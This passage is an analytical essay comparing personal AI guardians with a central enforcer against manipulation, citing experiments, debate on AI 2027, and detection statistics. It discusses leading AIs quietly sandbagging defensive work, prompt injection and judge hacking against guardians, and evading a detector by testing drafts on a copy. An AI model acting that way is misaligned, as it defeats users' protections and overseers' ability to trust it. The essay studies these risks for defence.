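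The Nanny's main safeguard, that it must not take any action a strong majority would oppose, also becomes weaker. The safeguard can restrain a system that polices laboratories, because the policing has little effect on what people think of laboratories. But a system that polices manipulation decides which messages people receive, so over time it would influence the majority that is supposed to restrain it. A skilled manipulator could also turn the majority against a necessary action, or exploit the Nanny's duty to listen to thoughtful people.

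Missing a case of manipulation is also usually less harmful than missing a dangerous technology. One engineered virus could kill a large part of humanity, so an enforcer against such technology has to catch nearly everything. Swindlers mostly harm people one at a time, so a system that stopped nine frauds in ten would do a great deal of good. Preventing manipulation is therefore a weaker reason for watching everyone all the time, unless the targets command weapons or make up a large part of an electorate.

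### Why one enforcer might do better than many guardians

Personal guardians protect only the people who have them. They may even put everyone else at greater risk, because a swindler who can't reach protected households will spend more time calling the others. An enforcer could shut down the swindler's whole operation.

People might also compete to have the stronger guardian. The guardian Gwern proposes would write on its owner's behalf as well as screen what she reads, so it would also try to persuade other people. If your landlord's guardian negotiates better than yours, you have a reason to buy a stronger one, and then so does he. An enforcer could hold everyone's guardian to the same rule, so neither of you would have to give up an advantage first.

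Some manipulation harms people who never received the message. A man who falls for a fraudulent investment may recruit his friends, and voters deceived about a war send other people's children to fight it. Each guardian serves one person, who may be happy with what she has come to believe. The hardest cases resemble Yudkowsky's sealed community. A cult leader could tell his followers how to set up their guardians, and each guardian would then screen out outsiders who tried to reach its owner. Only a system with some authority over the guardians could do much about this.

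Some experimental evidence suggests that separate agents can serve a group badly even when no one means harm. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested AI agents in 77 scenarios where several users wanted more of something than was available. Either a single agent, the coordinator, acted for all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, in three of the four settings.

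| What the users shared | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents after a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 30% | 64% | Better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight, with a lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline (share of the best possible value) | 81% | 92% | 97%, with a lead agent and a stated order of priority |
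| A full clinic calendar (urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3%, with common instructions to every agent |

In the fourth setting, groups made a joint food order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. Someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but when it ordered, that agent had the message in front of it only 47 to 67 percent of the time. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent also made an unfounded claim about someone, according to the researchers' judge model, Claude Opus 5.

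With the computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all also fell as groups grew, from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. In the clinic, knowing the facts was often not enough. In 80 percent of the cases where information about a patient arrived in pieces over several calls and Opus 5's agents missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

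Only part of this carries over to guardians. The agents were competing for something scarce, but a guardian that blocks a call uses up nothing that other guardians need. Guardians would share information, since one that recognised a new fraud could warn the rest. The clinic results suggest that the others might receive the warning and not act on it. But nobody in these experiments was trying to deceive the agents, and the largest group had 52 of them, not millions. Paliskara and colleagues also used a coordinator that was trying to serve everybody, and people doubt that a central enforcer would.

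The results in the table's last column also weaken the argument for a single system. With the right instructions or a lead agent, separate agents outperformed a coordinator working from its original instructions. This supports some central direction, but much less than an enforcer would have.

### Armouring the sheep or hunting the wolves

Buterin takes the opposing view in *My response to AI 2027*, where he calls for more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting down every wolf requires a dominant power that watches everyone. In a world with several powers, each would regard the others' hunters as a threat. He also warns that a powerful AI could take over a top-down defence and use it to attack, and that people who rely on one dominant AI lose their means of resisting if it goes wrong. He calls these arguments speculative.

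Suppose that any protective system has a 1 percent chance of a serious hidden fault. If a hundred million people have personal guardians with unrelated faults, about a million of them will have a bad one. A single enforcer has the same expected number of victims, but a 99 percent chance of harming nobody and a 1 percent chance of harming everybody. The million people with bad guardians have neighbours whose guardians work, and who may notice that something is wrong. If the enforcer fails, it may also block the messages people would have used to warn one another. In terms of Yudkowsky's deck of cards, a world with an enforcer draws only one card, but everyone's safety depends on it.

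Police forces already arrest swindlers, and Buterin's objection doesn't apply to that. The dispute is over giving the job of stopping manipulators to a single system that sees everything and that nobody can remove.

An enforcer that saw everything would seriously intrude on people's privacy. Many effective manipulative messages contain no suspicious links or other obvious tricks, so it would have to read ordinary correspondence, including what a daughter writes to her mother about an uncle's new girlfriend. If one message in ten thousand were manipulative, and the enforcer caught all of these but wrongly stopped one honest message in a thousand, about ten of every eleven messages it stopped would be honest. A personal guardian could have the same error rate, but its owner could review the messages it held back and overrule it.

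Goertzel replies that surveillance is spreading anyway, and cites David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* for the view that we will all soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. But a Nanny could easily watch people without their being able to watch it.

Other critics doubt that the Nanny is the easier machine to build. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. A Nanny that doesn't improve itself avoids the problem of keeping its goals intact through repeated redesign. But its designers would still have to express what people value in terms that a machine cannot misread, and get this right before giving it power over the world. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are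 right, Goertzel's fourth premise fails, and the Nanny would not work as a stopgap.

Goertzel found it wholly implausible that a Nanny AI could be harder to build than a self-improving AI that keeps its goals. He may be right, but Muehlhauser and Salamon need only the weaker claim that the two are about equally hard. Turchin and colleagues think the difficulty depends on how capable the Nanny is. One as far above people as people are above apes would be as hard to control as any other superintelligence, but a weaker one might be able to police research while remaining under human control. Policing manipulation narrows that range, because the enforcer would have to understand persuasion at least as well as the best persuader, and would need a rule based on a concept that people find hard to define.

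The politics may be even harder. The same authors think that a Nanny might need a united world government first, and that countries probably wouldn't form one peacefully unless an AI disaster frightened them into it. A country that tried to install an enforcer on its own could provoke a war just by announcing the plan, since its rivals would have a strong reason to strike before the system was ready.

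Somebody would also have to write the rule. Bill Hibbard raised this problem in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which discussed the safety guidelines of Yudkowsky's institute. He objected that the guidelines set no rigorous standards for words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken", so the wealthy organisations able to build the largest AIs could define them to suit themselves. He expected the dangerous systems to be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, and he wanted elected governments to regulate them. "Manipulation" is at least as open to interpretation as those words. A company that wrote the rule could exempt its own advertising, and a government could stretch it to cover the opposition.

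### How long the rule would last

Human institutions change partly because the people in them die, quarrel or change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) explains how institutions run by AI of about human ability could avoid this. They could store a detailed statement of their values in many places and use digital error correction to keep it exact. To judge a new kind of case, they could start a fresh copy of the original AI, whose values had had no chance to drift. They could also ask many copies with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote. A very cautious institution could keep its AIs away from any line of thought that might change their values. If it also had unchallenged economic and military power, it could watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them, and could last for millions of years.

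The argument is about feasibility and assumes that people have learned to give AI systems the values they intend. Lasting stability is not always bad, since people might use it to preserve democracy. But a mistake in a rule about manipulation could prevent its own correction. Suppose the rule treats every strong appeal to fear or pity as manipulation. The enforcer would have stopped campaigners against slavery, who relied on harrowing pictures and stories. Anyone who wanted to change the rule would need to show people the suffering it had allowed to continue, and the enforcer would stop that too. A mistaken ban on some kind of laboratory is easier to correct because everyone remains free to argue against it.

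A fixed term limits the damage, but Goertzel admits that his figure of 200 years is somewhat arbitrary, and he would consider launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems were still unsolved. By then, an enforcer against manipulation would have spent 200 years deciding which arguments people heard, including arguments about whether to renew it. The end of the term would not return control to people either, because his Nanny hands over to a more intelligent AI.

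A time limit on the enforcer makes most sense when the danger will pass. Goertzel's Nanny has a natural end point, the day when humanity knows how to bring about a good Singularity, but it is hard to name such a day for manipulation. A shorter term, say ten years, would give people more chances to correct a mistake, but they might not agree on whether to keep the enforcer. If it lapsed unless they renewed it, a manipulator would only have to keep them arguing past the deadline, but if it continued unless they repealed it, the same deadlock would keep a bad rule in force.

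The alternative is a rule that people can amend at any time. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution whose values can change only if certain people decide to change them. Those people would become the most valuable targets for any persuader. Letting the whole population decide spreads the risk but doesn't remove it.

Requiring two votes a year apart could screen out a good deal of short-lived persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of a persuasive AI conversation had disappeared after five to ten months. It would do little against a persuader who kept talking to people all year, and people who had found a real flaw in the rule would have to wait longer to change it.

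### A common minimum and other mixtures

There are options between one system and millions of independent ones. Even the Sysop Scenario allowed for communities to run their own virtual operating systems on top of the underlying one. They could live by very different rules, as long as none of them allowed its members to abuse anyone.

Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of Nanny. The first and simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a single ban. The second is a large AI, built by an international project, that relies more on stored knowledge than on flexible reasoning. The third is an "AI police" made up of many narrow systems, and the fourth is Goertzel's full Nanny. They also discuss a looser net of many advanced AIs with different values that keep one another in check. The variety protects against a mistake in any one system's goals. They leave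 open whether such a net would stay balanced, break down into war or end with one AI in charge.

A modest version would have every guardian apply the same minimum rule against manipulation. The rule might forbid only things that hardly anyone defends, such as impersonating a relative to get money. Beyond that, each person would choose how strict her guardian should be about advertising, sermons or political appeals. A mistake in the minimum rule would do less harm than a mistake in a complete definition of manipulation, because the rule would cover much less of what people say to each other.

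A small central body could handle what guardians can't do alone. If several guardians reported the same account, the body could investigate and close the account without reading everyone else's messages. This would have been enough to stop the false nephew, because his forty identical pleas would have produced a cluster of reports. Organised groups could abuse this system with false reports, just as they could abuse shared clickbait labels. The body would also miss a manipulator who wrote something different to each victim.

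A rule shared by all AI guardians can backfire if the guardians are too similar. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents built on a GPT model choose between routes. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other almost empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. Similarly, a warning sent to millions of similar guardians might make them all block the same honest charity on the same day, even though they appeared to judge independently.

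It also matters whether guardians can get round the common rule. In the group orders and bookings that Paliskara and colleagues studied, written house rules against overriding others and ordering too early improved the Claude teams, but they still performed well below the coordinator. A change to the platform did more. The researchers took runs in which the agents had failed to honour a request and repeated them with a check that stopped any agent from placing the order until it had read its messages. Opus 5's agents then honoured the request in 73 percent of the runs, compared with 46 percent when the researchers repeated them without the check. A messaging service could similarly hold any request for money from a newly logged-in phone until the account's owner had confirmed it on the old one. The service would not need to read the rest of the aunt's messages or decide what counts as manipulation.

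## Whether a guardian can recognise and withstand a stronger manipulator

A messaging service can hold a suspicious request for money without understanding the message, but most manipulation has no such obvious sign. A guardian usually has to work out how a persuader's text is meant to affect the reader, and the persuader may be more capable than the guardian.

### The persuader against the analyser

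Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* addresses a scenario in which people might fail to protect themselves because a superintelligent AI convinces enough of them that they don't need to, and in which anyone who tried to build defences would look like a criminal. Buterin objects that this sets the AI against a person on her own. In the world he wants, the AI would face a person helped by an analyser that works for her and is only slightly less intelligent than the AI.

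This argument depends on five conditions. Somebody must build the analyser in time, and it must really be on her side. It must stay close to the persuader in ability. Spotting manipulation must not be so much harder than producing it that the analyser fails even when it is only slightly less able than the persuader. She must also act on what the analyser tells her.

Buterin argues only that people should stop treating the persuader's victory as certain. He does not claim that all this will happen, and he accepts that defence is unrealistic if one AI developer gets far ahead of everyone else.

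### Who would build the analyser

Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, doubts in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that the analyser would exist in time. In the scenario's darker ending, the leading company, OpenBrain, wrongly believes that it has made its AI safe, and nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario a few pages long. He predicted that Buterin could easily describe analysers resisting the AI's persuasion but would get stuck explaining who had built them and when. On AI 2027's timetable, nobody has the technical ability to build them until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI may already be undermining anyone who tries.

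Abram Demski pointed out in the same discussion that the defensive technology would come from AI, and that the best AIs in the scenario are allies. They could quietly fail to produce an analyser, or produce a poor one. Tom Davidson thought this might expose them. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts for another fifty. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have some evidence that it was holding back, and could train it to stop.

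Kokotajlo replied that people would not agree on what such evidence meant. He compared the staff to the public today, many of whom don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power. The company could do more to prevent this, he said, but there is no consensus that its failure to do so is damning. Lukas Finnveden answered that pressure from nearly everyone would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed that it would if the company's whole staff distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees.

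Eli Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could learn to tell a loyal AI from a disloyal one. Disloyal AIs would have to keep people from finding a test, perhaps for a long time, which could constrain systems only somewhat more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of the delusions some develop while talking to chatbots.

Kokotajlo's challenge is hard to answer in the scenario, where everything happens within a few years and the most trusted AI is the manipulator. He agrees that a slower timetable would leave more room for defences. The challenge barely applies to swindlers and advertisers, who cannot stop other people from building analysers. One partial answer is to build analysers now, from models too weak to deceive their makers for long. But an analyser that people trust because it is old and limited falls further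 behind the persuader every month.

### How far behind a guardian would be

A guardian that answers only to its owner would most naturally use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these trail the best closed models, which are available only through a company's service. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when the model came out a month earlier, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

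Other estimates are less favourable. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at 4 months. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests, gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. A new kind of manipulation is more like a private test, because developers can't tune a model for something they haven't seen.

The faster AI improves, the larger the capability gap a given lag produces. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)), and a lag of three months means tasks about 1.5 times as long. If research sped up until task lengths doubled every month, a three-month lag would mean tasks eight times as long.

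Kokotajlo says that, with this kind of acceleration, a six-month lead is probably too big for the defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making it trustworthy to take more than three months. Davidson replied that six months hardly matters if an AI needs years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. His reply is less reassuring about persuasion, which doesn't require that infrastructure.

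A home guardian would lag further. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, roughly thirty times as many as the model on Buterin's laptop. A guardian that uses the best closed model, rented from the company that made it, would not lag behind other users of that model, but its owner would depend on that company. Raschka notes that the companies may also have stronger, unreleased models.

Most manipulators have no secret model. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance fraud, reports interviews with 34 insiders about their use of AI, all of whom said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. A guardian could well be a stronger system than ChatGPT. General ability may not decide the outcome, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra computing power in training made models only slightly more persuasive. A persuader with special training could be further ahead than its age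 suggests, and so could a guardian trained to detect manipulation.

### What detectors catch

Most tests so far have used fraud, because researchers can say for certain whether a message was a scam. For *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 conversations between a renter and someone offering a home. A fifth had nothing wrong, and each of the rest had one problem: the contact had no authority to act, had no control over the property, could not offer enough independent proof, or sent the renter to an unauthorised place to pay or hand over documents. Five language models read each conversation as it unfolded. At each step, they chose whether to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named any suspected problem.

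No model told the renter to go ahead with a harmful payment, but one model intervened in none of the scams and another in 96.3 percent. Models also often intervened for the wrong reason, or identified the problem and did nothing about it. The reason matters because the renter acts on it. If a guardian wrongly questions the agent's identity, she may phone the agency, confirm that he works there, and send her deposit to the wrong account. The scripts were fixed, so these models never faced a scammer who changed tactics after a warning.

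Training for the task can matter more than size. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Google's Gemini wrongly classed 351 harmless messages as scams, while a small model trained on labelled scam data made 4 mistakes in 1,426 cases. This suggests that a guardian with limited hardware could still detect scams well, although the small model was trained to detect known kinds of scam.

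Manipulation that isn't fraud is harder to detect. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) tested how well models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, both now old, detect seven kinds of harmful influence. They scored between 65.2 and 89.7 percent, and were consistently weak at spotting attempts to undermine a person's autonomy, which are what a guardian is meant to stop.

Even a perfect detector of manipulative tactics might not show when those tactics are changing someone's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice about money, work, health or relationships. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. The researchers applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, and found that the results did not correlate with how far people's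 beliefs had moved. Akbulut and colleagues' work on manipulative cues suggests the same.

Asking language models to directly predict the change in belief worked better. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual change, so they accounted for roughly 9 to 25 percent of the variation. A guardian with this ability could pick out some conversations for a closer look, but it would often be wrong about which ones had changed its owner's mind.

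### Four false alarms a day

Manipulative messages are rare, which makes an accurate guardian look much less accurate to its owner. Suppose a woman receives 200 messages a day and one in a thousand is manipulative. Her guardian catches 99 percent of the manipulative messages and wrongly stops 2 percent of the harmless ones. It will then stop about four harmless messages a day but catch a manipulative one only about every five days.

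She gets a manipulative message about once every five days, and the guardian nearly always catches it. It also stops 2 percent of some 200 harmless messages, or about four a day. Over a year it stops around 72 manipulative messages and 1,460 harmless ones, roughly 20 harmless messages for every manipulative one. The chance that any particular stopped message is manipulative is

0.198 / (0.198 + 3.996) ≈ 4.7 percent,

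where the two numbers are the manipulative and harmless messages stopped on an average day.

Catching the last 1 percent of manipulative messages would hardly change this figure. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent for half of the stopped messages to be manipulative. The guardian could reach that rate by stopping only the most blatant cases, but then it would miss the careful persuaders it was supposed to handle.

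The guardian could instead check fewer messages. Suppose only five of the 200 ask for money, a password or a signature, and any manipulative message is always among them. A guardian that checked only those five would stop about one harmless message and two manipulative ones every ten days. At least for fraud, this is a strong argument for guarding actions, as Forethought's design does.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the guardian does. Four mistaken warnings in the margin each day are a nuisance, but four wrongly blocked messages could include a job offer or news from a hospital. A guardian with these error rates could reasonably warn about a message, or look for more evidence, in many cases where it should not block the message.

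### Manipulation spread over many messages

The example treats each message as manipulative or harmless, but romance fraud can consist almost entirely of harmless messages. A stranger apologises for texting the wrong number, befriends the victim, and asks about their health for two months before mentioning an investment. The opening message contains little to object to, and the fraud depends on the replies. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analysed scam texts posted on Reddit and found that language models misclassified "wrong number" messages more often than any other kind.

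*Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes a test of three commercial content filters on 250 computer-generated romance frauds, each lasting seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. The filters checked one message at a time and correctly identified none of the frauds. One filter flagged 18.8 percent of the conversations, but always because of an innocent remark, such as a fond joke about awkwardness misclassified as harassment. Another caught 97.6 percent of tax scams, which use threats and urgency. Two of the filters screen for abusive language rather than fraud, and the conversations ended before anyone asked for money, so a specialised detector might do better.

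The same researchers tested whether a week of friendly messages can produce obedience. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted with two partners, unaware that one was an AI instructed to deny being one. At the end, 46 percent installed an app that the AI recommended, while 18 percent installed one that the human recommended. The group was small, and trying an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Velez and colleagues' eight weeks of hidden political persuasion barely changed anyone's views, so a long campaign is not enough by itself. Unlike the political chatbot, the romance fraudster has a relationship that the victim wants to keep.

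A guardian can respond by judging the whole conversation. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that starts investigating after three messages. It keeps a running summary, which includes who the sender claims to be and who they appear to be. It investigates again every five messages if nothing looks wrong, or every two if the threat looks high. The detector recognised all 83 romance frauds in a public collection and classified 97.8 percent of conversations correctly on a test covering eight types of scam.

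Judging conversations instead of messages also reduces false alarms, because a person has far fewer conversations than messages. If she has 15 conversations in progress and the guardian wrongly flags 2 percent, she will probably have no false alarms. The weak point is the summary, which may omit a remark that seems trivial in the first week but becomes important in the sixth.

A campaign can also reach her through several channels. A neighbour shares an article about a burglary, a new acquaintance mentions another, and a video about home security appears that evening. Every item may be true, yet together they may convince her that her street is far more dangerous than it is. A guardian could notice this only if it saw all her channels and knew which reports she had not received. It would then have to judge whether her overall view of the street was fair, which is much harder than recognising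 a scam.

### Whether a warned person chooses better

Recognising manipulation helps little if the protected person ignores the warning. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate them in ten of its 28 replies, for example by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. For one group, whenever a separate model detected manipulation, a cartoon dog next to the chat barked and the screen showed a short question that the participant could dismiss.

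People with the dog followed 53.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 percent in a group without it, and 13 percent chose the worse hotel, compared with 50 percent. But they were no better at identifying which messages were manipulative, and 80 percent of participants across the whole experiment did not flag any. The warning seems to have made people pause at the right moment without teaching them what was wrong with the messages.

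More demanding versions did not help more. When participants had to type an answer to the dog's question before going on, they followed 63 percent of the manipulative recommendations, which was not reliably different from having no dog. Participants given a lesson about manipulation beforehand followed about 60 percent, but with 30 people in each group, that drop was also too small to be sure of.

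In the group with dismissable warnings, the dog barked at about four of the 18 replies that were meant to be harmless and missed between one and two of the ten manipulative ones. At that rate, the woman who gets 200 messages a day would get about 45 false alarms a day. The researchers measured compliance only with manipulative recommendations, so the study doesn't show whether the barking also put people off good advice.

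General warnings look weaker. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told one group that the chatbot would promote sponsored products and labelled those products prominently, but only 35.1 percent of that group detected its bias. People also largely stood by their choices after learning how the chatbot had persuaded them, which is a reason for a guardian to speak up before they decide.

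Buterin's analyser could explain what was wrong with the persuader's case as well as warn the user. Experiments on AI debate come closest to this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar science and technology. The share of people who chose the correct answer rose from 41.3 percent before reading a debate to 57.6 percent afterwards. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser instructed to defend one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy did not improve (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise reports that debate outperformed a single adviser for every type of judge tested.

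Hearing both sides therefore helps, though more than four in ten people still chose the wrong answer. Combining individual judgements by majority vote helped a little more. When Carro and colleagues did this, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent.

Weaker AI judges gained less from debate, which matters if a guardian must itself judge a stronger system's argument. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Accuracy for Gemma, a small open model of the kind that runs on a laptop, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing, apparently because the extra arguments confused it.

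Buterin's claim needs a further test, because the debaters in this experiment were equally capable. His analyser would be weaker than its opponent, and might have to defend the truth against replies it could not anticipate as well as its opponent could anticipate its own. Proponents of debate hope that a convincing lie is harder to construct than to refute. If it is much harder, an analyser could still succeed while months behind its opponent, but a debate between identical models cannot show how much harder it is.

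### Attacks on the guardian itself

A persuader who knows about the guardian will write for both the guardian and the person it protects. It may hide instructions to the guardian in an ordinary message, an attack called prompt injection that worries Gwern and Buterin. It may also exploit the guardian's typical mistakes without giving it any instructions. Carro and colleagues cite research in which AIs trained by debating before a weaker AI judge learned to exploit that judge, a problem known as judge hacking.

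The 99 percent catch rate applies only if the persuader can't practise. Suppose it can test drafts on a copy of the guardian, and each draft independently has a 1 percent chance of getting through. After a hundred drafts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The persuader then sends only a draft that worked. Hackenburg and colleagues' small model became more persuasive through the same kind of selection, but here the persuader selects drafts for evasion.

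Buterin prefers open models, which anyone can examine for hidden loyalties, but anyone can also practise manipulating them. A guardian that keeps learning from its owner's private messages, as Gwern proposes, would be harder to copy. But it would also learn from persuaders' messages, so a patient persuader could try to make a false history look normal to the guardian before relying on it.

Other attacks target the guardian's owner. A persuader could send many borderline messages until she tires of the alarms and switches them off. Or it could tell her that the guardian is faulty and is keeping things from her, and four false alarms a day would give her plenty of evidence for this.

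Payment limits and checks through a second channel work even when the guardian doesn't recognise manipulation. A guardian could also slow the persuader down, since the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to keep to their pace. It could limit unfamiliar senders to short messages with long waits between them, without judging the content. This would inconvenience honest strangers and barely hinder a romance fraudster who can spend two months on a victim.

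## Whether filtering what someone sees is itself a way of shaping beliefs

A guardian that holds strangers to short, slow messages doesn't judge what they write. Even so, its owner will hear less from strangers and more from people she already knows, and over the years her opinions may well show it. A filter that judges content has more influence still. The worry can be put as an argument:

1. Selecting which messages reach a person changes what she believes.
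2. The guardian can foresee the change.
3. It selects messages with that foresight.
4. So the guardian shapes her beliefs on purpose.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't follow that the guardian manipulates her. Parents and teachers also shape beliefs on purpose, and people are mostly grateful for it.

### What selection does to beliefs

The best evidence that selection matters comes from social media. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model picked out posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic rules. For a week, the extension pushed such posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into other people's.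 On a 100-point scale of warmth towards the opposing party, people who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than a control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News, "We didn't remove anything." People could still find the demoted posts by scrolling far enough.

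Two points is a small effect for an intervention that cut one group's exposure to these posts by 91 percent, and some filters seem to have no effect at all. Earlier research on Facebook and Instagram found that switching off the ranking algorithm left political attitudes unchanged. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation. They paid nearly 5,000 American users to spend seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but did not change their party loyalty. Switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Someone who turns off her AI guardian may likewise not return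 to the opinions she would have had without it.

Summaries are filters too, and a busy person might well ask her guardian for one. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found in an experiment with 2,004 people that views on disputed topics moved towards the position of an AI summary on a page of search results. Attitudes moved more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. A summary can have this effect without containing any false sentences, and *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) treats selective omission as a form of bias in its own right.

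### Foresight and purpose

Shen and colleagues found that language models predict only roughly how far one conversation will move one person. But a guardian that makes thousands of selections a year doesn't have to be right about each message. It can rely on averages, as Piccardi and colleagues did when they predicted the direction of their result before running the experiment.

It is more doubtful that a guardian chooses what to show because of how it predicts beliefs will change. A librarian who orders more gardening books knows that some borrowers will take up gardening, but she may have ordered them only because people asked. Developers could test a guardian by keeping the message the same and changing the forecast. If it would block a fake tax demand whatever effect it predicted on its owner's opinion of the tax office, the forecast isn't its reason for blocking it. Developers could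 also build a filter that makes no forecasts about beliefs.

Leaving out the forecasts may not stop a guardian from shaping beliefs. A guardian trained to earn its owner's later approval will favour whatever selections lead to approval, including any that make her easier to please, even if it never predicts a belief. Commercial feeds already work somewhat like this. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) quotes a simplified ranking formula that gives a post one point for a probable "like", three for a comment and ten for a share, and subtracts points for probable clickbait. The formula doesn't include beliefs, yet Brown argues that such systems affect who their users become.

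*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of a person who learns partly from the world and partly from an AI assistant. As she sees more of the world through the assistant, she learns more slowly from the world itself, and the assistant's values influence hers more strongly. This is only a model, but the effect occurs in it without anyone intending to change her mind.

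The argument therefore applies to a guardian that chooses messages for their effect on belief, or whose training rewarded it for doing so. Other filters shape beliefs as a side effect, and that effect can be just as large.

### Withholding three warnings in seven

Filtering can steer even a person who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the filter works. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with an economic model in which a prosecutor chooses which tests and witnesses an investigation will use, then must report the outcome honestly. The judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she convicts 60 percent of all defendants.

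The same numbers apply to a guardian. Suppose a woman receives investment proposals, of which 30 percent are good. A consumer group issues a true warning about every bad proposal and never about a good one. She accepts a proposal if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. Her guardian, whose developer earns a commission, wants her to accept as many as possible.

If the guardian passes on every warning, she accepts the 30 good proposals in each hundred and rejects the 70 bad ones. Now suppose it withholds three in every seven warnings, chosen at random. Thirty bad proposals then arrive without a warning, alongside the 30 good ones, so the chance that a proposal without a warning is good is

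0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough for her to accept all 60. She knows the rule, every message she reads is true, and her arithmetic is correct. If the guardian withheld more than three in seven, the chance would fall below one half and she would reject everything.

| What the guardian does | What she believes it does | Proposals accepted, of 100 | Right decisions, of 100 |
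|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no guardian and no warnings) | – | 0 | 70 |
| Passes on every warning | The truth | 30 | 100 |
| Withholds three warnings in seven | The truth | 60 | 70 |
| Withholds every warning | The truth | 0 | 70 |
| Withholds every warning | That it passes on every warning | 100 | 30 |

With the three-in-seven rule, she makes 70 right decisions in a hundred, as many as if she had no guardian and refused every proposal. She still receives four in seven of the warnings, but they no longer help her.

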